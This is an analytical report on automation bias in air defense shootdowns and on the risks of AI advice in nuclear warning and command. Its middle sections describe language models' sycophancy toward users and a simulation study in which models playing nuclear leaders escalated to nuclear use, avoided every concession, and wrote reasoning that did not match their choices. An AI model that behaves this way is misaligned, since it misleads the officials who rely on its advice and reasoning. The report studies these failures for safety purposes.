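Biddle goes too far in suggesting that the incident could really have led to human extinction. Nuclear war would have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to then keep escalating. The evidence does not show how likely any of these steps was. Still, the mistake was dangerous because the ship belonged to a nuclear-armed country.

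### The school in Minab

A deadly American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, often comes up in discussions of military AI. The strike happened during a campaign that relied heavily on automated targeting. According to Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the campaign's first 24 hours, helping the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time.

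The evidence about this strike points mainly to old data. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had not updated it to show the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the military would have selected the Revolutionary Guard complex at the site in advance, using intelligence and satellite images, and that it mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

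The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times account of the investigation, reports that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that its computer systems did not exchange data. This is compatible with the account of outdated information, since one analyst may have known about the school while the main target file remained unchanged. In several of the air defense accidents, someone on the same side also had information that could have prevented the shot.

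No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target. Automation may still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them, but this is unproven, because it is not publicly known whether anyone verified this one. The Decoder quotes Shanahan as saying there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could already barely find people to do it. If so, the military added faster software to a field that was already short of people who could catch mistakes.

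### How language models differ from older aids

A Patriot console showed its crew a symbol for an incoming missile with no supporting explanation, while a language model can write several paragraphs on why a cargo looks suspicious. Those reasons can help a careful reader find a mistake, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer. Intelligence officers are used to judging colleagues partly by how well they argue. That habit is less useful with a language model, which can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

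The sources behind an answer can also be hard to see. During the false alarm of November 1979, officers could compare NORAD's display with data from particular satellites and radars. A language model, by contrast, may combine documents the analyst supplies, material it finds online, and patterns it learned in training. Some systems cite documents, which makes checking easier, but a citation only shows where a statement came from. The reader still has to judge whether the conclusion follows, and some readers will not have clearance to see the original intelligence.

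Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that match their own views. An analyst who asks which items on a manifest could belong to a nuclear weapons program may get a list of possible matches, even if a neutral question about the cargo would have produced no alarm. The wording of the ship analyst's query is not public, so sycophancy is only one possible explanation in that case. It would be especially dangerous in a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. The radar on the Vincennes kept recording a climb while a petty officer insisted that the aircraft was diving, whereas a language model might have agreed with him.

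The same mistake can also appear in several offices at once. Suppose two analysts are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong about 1 time in 400. If they give the same documents to the same model and accept its answer, they could both be wrong about 1 time in 20. A commander who sees two matching reports might think one confirms the other, as Patriot crews reportedly did before the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

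According to Schuler, CNN found that American military organizations still use different AI systems and safety procedures. This makes them less likely to all make the same error, but CNN also found no common standard for checking the systems' output. An office that checks carefully may therefore receive reports from one that does not, with no easy way to tell. The Pentagon is meanwhile expanding its use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to the strikes themselves.

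Language models could also prevent some mistakes. In 1995, software that searched Russia's official correspondence might have found, within seconds, Norway's notice of its rocket launch. An officer could ask a model for the strongest case that an alarm is false. These uses are safer when the model directs people to evidence they can examine themselves.

### "Epistemic capture"

In September 2026, Shanahan said in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most advanced AI models increase the familiar risk of automation bias. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he described as "more insidious and potentially more dangerous".

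He introduced the term as part of a broader argument that the most serious nuclear risks may come less from giving AI authority over weapons than from its effects on the people who have that authority. AI could change the information they receive, speed up their decisions and shape what they believe. He added that AI will increasingly act on people's behalf. The pace of change since his 2025 article had made him more worried.

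His argument points to a problem that automation bias does not fully cover. A Patriot operator who accepts a wrong missile label has trusted one output too much, and an investigator can later identify that moment. But if a commander's maps, summaries and estimates of enemy intentions all depend partly on AI, the commander could compare them carefully, find that they agree and still be wrong. More caution about any one recommendation would not solve this, because the commander would be checking it against other information that AI had also shaped.

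Human staffs can mislead leaders in the same way. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. AI might make such failures more common by quickly spreading one mistaken interpretation through many offices, or rarer by drawing attention to evidence that people had overlooked.

To study a gradual change in beliefs, researchers would need to follow whole teams through long exercises, with and without AI, and compare how well the teams understood what was happening. The usual automation bias experiments can't settle the question because they test reactions to single pieces of advice.

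### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

Another concern is that a model might recommend escalation more readily than a person would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently.

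The models played 21 games. Each pair played six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action to represent an accident, and only that model was told it was accidental.

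Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 percent of the games. That figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons. Payne reports the rates of use as percentages. If each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, those percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Used at least tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
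|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

Even without the accidents, these are very high rates of nuclear use. The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most peaceful action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9 percent of their choices.

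Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models to choose than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, because every match produced a winner and no real people died when a model used nuclear weapons. A model playing a leader might therefore fight harder than it would advise a real president to.

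No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared even older language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

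Framing seems to have mattered in Payne's games as well. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight and won six. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. But the change was large, so an AI adviser that seemed restrained when tested in a planning exercise lasting several days might recommend something very different to a president with seven minutes to decide.

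The models' written reasoning would also have been a poor guide for a human reader. GPT-5.2's reasoning described one large nuclear attack as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule then turned it into full nuclear war. In another game, Claude's reasoning included a warning that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but on the same turn it escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. An official who read that warning might have thought the model had allowed for the danger, even though its choice was no more cautious.

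These models made the decisions themselves, so the experiment did not test whether they would give a person the same advice or whether anyone would follow it. An AI adviser that also avoided concessions could do harm without recommending a nuclear strike. If it helped staff prepare a list of options and left out the compromises, a president might reject the most extreme options without ever seeing a peaceful one.

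## How far do the air defense lessons apply to nuclear decisions?

Several analysts compare air defense with nuclear warning. An article from the Stanley Center, a peace and security foundation, contrasts Petrov, who doubted his computer, with the Vincennes and Patriot crews, whom it describes as trusting their systems too much. That description fits the Patriot crews, but the Vincennes crew mostly misread correct information from their equipment.

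A narrower version of the comparison is more convincing. In both settings, a machine condenses sensor data into a conclusion, and a person with little time must decide whether to act on it. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) draws this comparison, noting that people were in the loop in both Patriot shootdowns but did not understand the automation well enough to control it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an extreme nuclear equivalent, in which AI handles every step from the sensors to a confident recommendation. A human leader would still make the decision, but based only on the AI's output.

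Whether the lesson applies depends on whether people in the nuclear system are more likely and better able than a Patriot crew to check a machine's output.

### Six differences

| | Air defense | Nuclear warning and command | Misplaced trust in the nuclear setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute for the crew that shot down the Tornado | About seven minutes for a president, but days or weeks for some decisions | About as likely in a surprise attack; less likely in slower decisions |
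| People | A small crew, sometimes cut off | Several command posts and advisers, but one person decides | Less likely, if they have separate information |
| Seniority | Operators trained on the system | Leaders who rarely or never use it | More likely |
| Real events | Nine Iraqi missiles in about 30 days | No nuclear missile attack, ever | Less likely for an alarm; more likely for an AI with a long clean record |
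| Feedback | A wrong shot soon becomes obvious | Fast after a false alarm, often absent after a bad assessment | More likely |
| Cost of error | A missed missile may kill the crew; a wrong shot kills friendly airmen | Launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war | Less likely, unless leaders fear losing their forces |

A president has more minutes than a Patriot crew but also more to absorb. The seven minutes assume a missile launched from Russian territory. Sankaran gives flight times as short as eight minutes, and on Blair's timeline the president does not hear the options until the ninth minute. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people in a hurry tend to rely on quick intuition instead of deliberation. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that the inherent scarcity of time in nuclear early warning, combined with opaque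 software, can marginalize the human who formally decides. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service question whether the United States should keep the option of a prompt launch, because the time pressure could cause an accident.

Slower decisions give people a chance to check, which is how officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it. After the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the officer in charge of the watch at headquarters let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire.

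A nuclear decision would involve more people than a Patriot engagement, which should help catch mistakes. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. After a warning of a nuclear attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and others, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Extra people catch mistakes when they have their own evidence and feel able to object, as the duty officers did in 1979 and 1980. Otherwise, they may just repeat the same conclusion with more authority. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

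Seniority probably makes misplaced trust in AI more likely, at least on technical questions. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who were bad at identifying aircraft changed their answers more often on an AI's advice, and most presidents are novices at reading warning data. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent output for reasoned judgment and be tempted to hand over responsibility for the decision. But senior people can demand a second opinion, and many have learned that confident reports can be wrong. No experiment has settled whether seniority helps or hurts. Kahn and colleagues tested only cadets, and note that mid- and late-career officers could be more or less prone to bias.

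Nuclear procedures also protect better against subordinates than against the president. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, writes that past reforms tried to prevent rogue commanders or mistakes in missile silos from causing an unauthorized launch. Those reforms do not stop a president from giving a valid order because of a false belief.

### Rare attacks and little feedback

Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so officers have good reason to doubt the next one. An AI that almost never raises an alarm could weaken that doubt. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that such a system might predict accurately in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then, people might have stopped thinking for themselves because of its good record.

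A record without false alarms is weaker evidence of a warning system's reliability than it seems. Suppose designers want no more than one false alarm in 10,000 days. They would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident from the record alone that the system met that target. Even then, they would not know whether it could recognize a real attack, because none would have occurred.

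Horowitz points out that designers would have to train a warning AI on simulated attacks for the same reason. This problem is serious for software that judges whether an attack is under way, but less serious for software that detects launches, because warning sensors regularly observe real rockets during missile tests and space launches. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

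Air defense crews get more feedback than nuclear officers, though the Army did not always use it. Arms Control Today reports that the Patriot system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000. It targeted friendly aircraft again in the 2003 Iraq war. Nuclear warning officers usually learn within minutes that an alarm was false, but analysts may never learn whether they were right about what an enemy intended. A mistaken launch might also leave nobody to apply the lesson.

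Horowitz is more hopeful about learning and expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Patriot's history does not fit this sequence well, because the Army was cautious about automatic mode in 1984 and became overconfident after using it in the 1991 Gulf War. Experience can teach users how much to trust a system only if they see enough failures, and users of a nuclear warning system may see very few.

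### How sure should someone be before acting?

Air defense and nuclear decisions differ most in how much harm a mistake does. Let F be the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and M the extra harm done by waiting during a real attack. Acting causes less expected harm than waiting only if the probability of an attack is higher than F / (F + M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong shot kills two airmen and a missile that gets through kills 38 soldiers. A crew trying to minimize deaths should then fire whenever it thinks the chance of a real missile is above 5 percent. Suppose also that launching nuclear weapons on a false alarm would be 100 times as bad as waiting during a real attack. The president should then be more than 99 percent sure that an attack is real before launching. The Navy's old advice to assume, when time is short, that an unidentified contact is an enemy may make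 sense for a ship, but it would be a terrible rule for a president.

Everyone in the nuclear system knows that a mistaken launch would be catastrophic, which should make them more careful, but how much more depends on what they think they would lose by waiting. Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. The United States has submarines that could retaliate later. Leaders who expected to lose their whole arsenal would see waiting as much riskier, and would be closer to the position of a Patriot crew that thinks a missile is about to hit it.

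### What one alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a single alarm should move a president toward 99 percent certainty.

Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in a million. In 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm would be about 1 percent.

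In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day might be 1 in 1,000. In 100 million such days there would be 100,000 attacks. The same sensor would detect 99,000 of them and give just under 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would then mean about a 91 percent chance of attack, which leaves about a one-in-eleven chance that nothing is coming.

If a second sensor is equally good and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days.

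| Chance of attack beforehand | After one alarm | After an alarm from a second, independent sensor | After an AI summarizes the first sensor's data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 1% | About 99% | Still about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 91% | About 99.999% | Still about 91% |

This is the logic of dual phenomenology, and it relies almost entirely on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a shared fault makes the second sensor give a false alarm on 1 percent of the days when the first one does. On an ordinary day, two alarms would then mean only about a 50 percent chance of attack, instead of 99 percent.

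### Why an AI summary is not a second sensor

An AI summary of the first sensor's data doesn't change the probability of an attack. If the sensor has mistaken sunlight for a rocket, the summary will repeat the mistake. But the summary arrives separately, uses different words and may include a confidence rating, so it can feel like confirmation. On an ordinary day, a president who treated it as a second sensor would believe that an attack was 99 percent likely when the correct figure was 1 percent.

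The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a simpler version of this problem. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's label, but the computer had already taken it into account when assigning that label.

AI can still help if it works from the raw data rather than just the alarm. It might detect, for example, that a heat source faded too soon to be a missile's engine. This better reading of the first sensor could greatly change the estimated probability of an attack. But if the sensor is sending false data, even a perfect reading of those data will be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the general point that machine learning can find patterns in existing information but cannot generate new facts from nothing.

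The same article argues that an AI combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report. Whether that is right depends on where in the system the AI gets its data. It is right if the data came through NORAD's affected computers. But an AI with the direct satellite and radar feeds that officers used to expose the error could also have noticed that those feeds conflicted with the warning, perhaps faster than the officers did.

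The War on the Rocks article asks whether the United States should require two AI systems, trained on different data and using different algorithms, whenever it uses AI in nuclear operations. A second system would offer some protection against a flaw in one model, or against an enemy who had learned to fool it, but not against a faulty sensor that supplied data to both.

The wording of an AI's report also matters. In the article's hypothetical example, software detects signs of a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the image alone may not support. A reader further up the chain could then count that conclusion as another piece of evidence.

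### Could AI advice lower the risk?

Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal errors in war, and that algorithms might prevent some of them. On the Vincennes, even a simple program that compared successive altitude readings could have warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

Better software might make nuclear warning systems more accurate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, write that this would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Agahi describes some ways to do it. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force that would help remove false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment.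 Checking for such patterns might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced missile counts that did not fit the pattern of a real attack.

Suppose AI cut the sensor's false alarms in the earlier example from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 without missing more attacks. False alarms would then come about once every 274 years instead of once every 27. That would be a large improvement, but on an ordinary day an alarm would still mean only about a 9 percent chance of attack. If officers became more than ten times as likely to act on an alarm as a result, the danger from false alarms would increase.

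Horowitz argues that AI could also give a president more time to think, and reduce the pressure for a hasty response, by recognizing a launch faster. On Blair's timeline, satellites detect the missile after one minute and the warning teams report after four, so an instant assessment would save at most about three minutes. That would be a valuable addition to the president's seven. But the warning teams use those minutes to judge whether the attack is real, so giving that time to the president would mean less human checking unless the teams kept working while the president deliberated.

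Military planners could also use the saved minutes to respond faster. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

Sankaran doubts that AI would add much speed to an already very fast warning system. He suggests training it on past false alarms and using it to generate arguments that an alarm is false. This could counter the pressure on frightened officers to believe that an attack is real. However, there are few well-documented serious false alarms to learn from, and the next one may have a new cause. An AI designed to argue one side would also generate arguments during a real attack, so officers should weigh the evidence it finds and not treat the existence of an argument as a sign that the alarm is false.

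In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. This is safer in peacetime, when experts have weeks to criticize the results. Even then, they would need to check for what the models leave out, because the models in Payne's simulated crises never chose a concession.

### The case against the comparison

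Skeptics argue that nobody is building the kind of system the comparison concerns. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and quotes a study that says nuclear command has long "synthesized automation but not autonomy". Horowitz adds that many warnings about AI assume governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work and test them, and leaders want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. He also thinks militaries have strong reasons to train warning officers to avoid automation bias.

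The historical record gives this view some support. None of the 147 American conferences about possible missile threats between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a launch, whereas American Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements in 2003. A nuclear launch requires much more than a Patriot launch does, and nuclear officers have been much better at rejecting false alarms.

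But the Army also wanted Patriot to work, and it still sent the system to war after tests showed that it tended to mistake aircraft for missiles. Keeping AI out of launch decisions is also less reassuring than it sounds, since Patriot's launchers fired on April 2, 2003, only after a person gave the order.

The nuclear record also comes from a system in which officers could compare separate sources themselves. If AI merged those sources into one assessment and officers stopped looking at the originals, that record would no longer be a good guide to their performance. Their situation would be more like that of a Patriot crew with one label on a screen.

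For now, the comparison may apply more to intelligence than to missile warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while its nuclear work includes using AI to protect NC3 against cyberattacks. Intelligence analysts usually have more time than a Patriot crew, but they have no equivalent of the ground radar that can contradict a satellite, unless someone deliberately finds a source that the AI did not use.

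## Which safeguards reduced errors in air defense?

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and again after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the American military changed its displays, its training and its rules about who may fire. Later wars are a poor test of whether these changes worked, because mistaken shootdowns are rare. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties in 2003. Even with an unchanged system, a second war with as many flights would have had about a 40 percent chance of one mistaken shootdown or none, assuming mistakes occur at random.

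Researchers have therefore mostly measured things that should make a mistaken shot less likely, such as how soon a crew notices the aircraft that matter. These measures are useful, but a crew can improve on them and still fire at the wrong aircraft.

### Displays for officers under stress

The Navy's main response to the loss of Flight 655 was a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons for the captain, decide what to do about aircraft. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that when the officers exchanged information about a situation, they were matching events to something they had seen before in 87 percent of cases and working out a new explanation in only 12 percent. Matching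 is fast, but it can go wrong when an airliner does several things that a fighter would also do.

The researchers also tested experienced officers on simulated versions of the Navy's existing displays. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They attributed one aircraft's behavior to another, and kept their first judgment of a threat even after new information arrived. Investigators had suspected nearly all of these errors aboard the Vincennes. This supports Ding's argument that even a very good crew might have struggled with the Aegis displays, although the researchers knew about the Vincennes and may have been looking for the same mistakes.

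The program then built a prototype display. Its designers wanted it to show data the ship already had, mostly as pictures instead of numbers, and to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

| Part of the display | What it shows | The error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude arrow | Whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending | Mistaking a climb for a dive |
| Track profile | The aircraft's past heights and distances, replayed each time an officer selects it | Relying on memory |
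| Response manager | Which planned actions are due and which the crew has taken | Forgetting a warning or repeating it |
| Priority buttons | The most urgent tracks, with new alerts marked | Fixating on one aircraft |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current judgment, what is unknown, and what the judgment assumes | Clinging to a first impression |

An arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have let the Vincennes crew see at a glance that the reported dive was wrong. Jaffe, the RCA engineer, had asked for much the same thing in the 1970s.

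The "basis for assessment" panel addresses a wider range of mistakes. For Flight 655, it could have listed the civilian code and the climb as evidence against an F-14. But the panel depends on its data. On the Gettysburg, it might have listed the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, unless someone had entered the IFF fault into the computer.

### What the display test found

Eight teams of expert Navy officers tried the prototype in a simulator. Each team went through four scenarios, two with the prototype and two with only the usual displays, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many aircraft, some hard to identify, appeared in a short time.

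| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Naming the aircraft that outside experts considered critical | Better early and midway through the scenario, no different late |
| Defending the ship in time against imminent threats | Better |
| Warning aircraft or aiming radar at them, when the rules required it | No difference |
| Voice messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |
| Firing on friendly or neutral aircraft | No count published |

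Noticing a critical aircraft earlier leaves more time to identify it. With the prototype, the officers also needed fewer messages to clear up confusion about speed, altitude and identity, and they tended to name tracks more precisely. Their teams asked somewhat more often which track an unclear order referred to, though that increase was not statistically significant. Such a question might have helped on the Vincennes, where the airliner's track number had changed.

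The results do not show that the display would stop a crew from shooting down an airliner. A display that made officers quicker to defend the ship against real threats could do so without helping them hold fire against a harmless aircraft. Morrison and colleagues argue that the basis for assessment panel makes mistaken engagements less likely, and the officers rated it highly for that purpose, but this is opinion rather than a measured reduction in errors. The officers mostly looked at other parts of the display. They found the panel most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but Rogers had little time on the Vincennes.

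The researchers lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the experiment does not show how much the arrow contributed. The simulator also could not reproduce the danger. But the officers were experienced and each team worked both with and without the display, so the evidence for it is better than the evidence for most of the other safeguards.

The display took little time to learn. In a later experiment, officers received a 45-minute computer tutorial before using it. Clutter could be a bigger problem than training, because a safeguard that adds information can obscure what matters. In their 2024 study for Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots faced so many alerts that they struggled to recognize that the plane had stalled. Officers in the TADMUS test likewise found the mostly textual parts of the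 display harder to use than the pictures.

### Places to intervene

A better display helps only if the crew can act on what it shows. Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few chances to intervene, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". With more of these, a crew might let the computer engage ballistic missiles but require approval for anything it labels an anti-radiation missile. That setting would have given the crew of a battery in automatic mode a reason to check a Tornado labeled that way before firing, without slowing its defense against Scuds.

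Aegis crews can separately switch on rules that send IFF queries, assign identities and remove false tracks, while a human still decides whether to fire. Patriot also separates identification from firing, but with fewer settings. We don't know whether the finer settings prevent mistakes, because no published experiment compares crews with and without them.

In 2003, the Army created an intervention point by putting launchers on standby, but it failed because the order that ended standby also released the shot. An intervention point should require an action that people cannot confuse with preparing to fire, and the console should show what that action will do. Kahn and colleagues partly blame a badly designed menu, with poorly distinguished choices, for the false warning of a ballistic missile attack sent to people in Hawaii in 2018.

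Requiring a person to approve each shot is also not enough. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. This probably refers to the Tornado, since other accounts put the batteries in automatic mode in the F-16 and F/A-18 incidents. If so, the Patriot crew could formally have refused to fire on the Tornado but had no information that would have led them to do so.

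Every added decision also takes time, which is the main cost in a large missile attack.

### Bringing users into the design

Designers could fix many of these problems more cheaply if operators tried the software before its basic structure was settled. In *Machine Failing*, Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made during the concept stage. Under the waterfall process, operators give their views long after that stage.

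Hawley tested an early Patriot control panel with users and found it so easy to trigger by accident that, he told Ding, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money. After 2003, the Army Research Laboratory began a project on whether Patriot operators were alert enough. The laboratory warned against blaming them too much and pointed to faulty early concepts that had become expensive to correct.

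TADMUS shows more directly what users can contribute. Its designers consulted Navy experts from the start, then watched officers use the first prototype. One panel used colored squares to compare each aircraft with a template of known threats. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers removed it. Officers also asked for the display to be linked to the map, and the next version included a map. Because officers tried the prototype before production, both changes were still easy to make. But the published results are for the first version, so they do not show that the changes improved decisions.

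The Air Force tried a similar approach in a 2025 experiment in Las Vegas. Seven teams of developers first watched crews choose weapons for targets without help from a machine, then built AI tools and revised them during testing, according to the Pentagon. In another experiment in the series, the best of several AI tools produced plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

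That result shows how good the tools have become at planning, but it provides little evidence that early user involvement helped, because the evaluation did not include tools built without watching crews. Choosing a weapon for a known target is also a different task from deciding whether the target is hostile, so an excellent planning aid could still help a crew shoot down a friendly jet.

Involving users has limits. They may not foresee how they will use a system in war. Ding notes that missile defense software can need very different settings in combat than in field tests. Hawley adds that specialists like him find design problems more easily once a prototype exists. The military would therefore have to pay for prototypes early, give experienced operators time to try them, and be willing to change the design afterward. Its usual contracts and schedules discourage this.

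### Training for cases nobody has drilled

Before 2003, Patriot training aimed mainly to get crews certified for duty, and instructors judged crews by how well they followed set procedures. Hawley thinks this made the operators brittle in the same way as the software. They could handle situations they had drilled but not unusual ones, when their help was most needed.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training, and instructors began teaching operators how to query Patriot to confirm or disprove its labels. The Army also came to accept that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. The new training may work better than simply ordering operators to check, which had little effect in Skitka's experiment, because it shows them how to do it.

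But the Army did not make training much longer. It mostly added the new material to existing courses and did not adopt the new methods that specialists had recommended. Cases like those of 2003 are also unfamiliar only the first time a crew practices them. If a crew repeats the Tornado shootdown until it knows the right answer, it is learning another drill, not practicing how to judge an unfamiliar situation.

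In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software. They occurred particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

This is the most direct evidence of how well the reforms worked, and it is discouraging but limited. Hawley does not give the number of tests or errors, so the errors may have become rarer without disappearing. The tests may also have been harder than most real engagements. His finding shows that the reforms were not enough, but better training might still work, because by his account the Army never fully tried it.

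The Navy's TADMUS researchers developed training that was closer to what Hawley wants. In 1999, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, wrote that earlier experiments had found it improved performance under stress. Most of those experiments used teams of three or five people. Their paper describes a shortened version:

1. Officers spend two and a half hours on computer lessons about decision-making, using ambiguous situations from a ship's combat information center.
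2. They attend a half-hour workshop on teamwork.
3. They spend two and a half hours on simulated missions and debriefings, first with an instructor leading and then with the officer acting as captain in charge.

In the debriefings, the team replays the mission, pausing at critical moments to compare what people believed with what was really there. One such moment occurs in the Persian Gulf scenarios, where the rules require a crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it. A hostile aircraft may be close enough to attack before it leaves that airspace. The crew has to work out how to handle this conflict, because a memorized procedure would not settle it.

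The researchers planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and the new display with eight that had neither. The teams filled the same kinds of posts as the crew of the Vincennes, including an identification supervisor and a tactical information coordinator. Five other teams had used the display without the training. No group would get the training without the display, so the experiment could not show the effect of the training alone. The researchers also struggled to get expert raters to agree on how well teams had performed. The paper describes the plan and early progress, not final results.

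All the TADMUS training would have taken about twelve and a half hours. That is little for a ship that may have to shoot down aircraft, but the Navy was short of time and people. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had shifted the emphasis toward training aboard ship, and the program developed a self-paced computer course. Such a course reaches more sailors, but sailors working alone get less practice at challenging a superior or noticing that a colleague has misread a number.

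### Keeping experienced crews

Hawley also wants Patriot operators to stay in their jobs longer. When he wrote, the Army was still routinely moving them to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Keeping them longer would disrupt the usual pattern of assignments and promotions. He describes no trial comparing longer-serving crews with others.

Experience should help a crew notice when something about a track is odd. It may help less with the limits of memory, since the Navy's experienced officers still confused climbing aircraft with descending ones in the simulator. Experience and better displays are therefore more useful together, because a skilled operator knows which detail to doubt and a good display lets the operator check it quickly.

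Simulators cannot fully replace experience. Hawley points out that human judgment matters most in extreme situations, which are also the hardest to train for. He adds that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

### More oversight before firing

After 2003, the Army also changed Patriot's chain of command and control to add oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley does not describe the new steps or report their results, so other shootdowns are the best guide to whether oversight helps.

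The mistaken shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 suggest that a supervisor needs information separate from the crew's. Neither Rear Admiral Less in 1988 nor the Patriot battalion's command post on April 2, 2003, added an independent check. Nuclear warning officers get an independent check from dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two different types of sensor.

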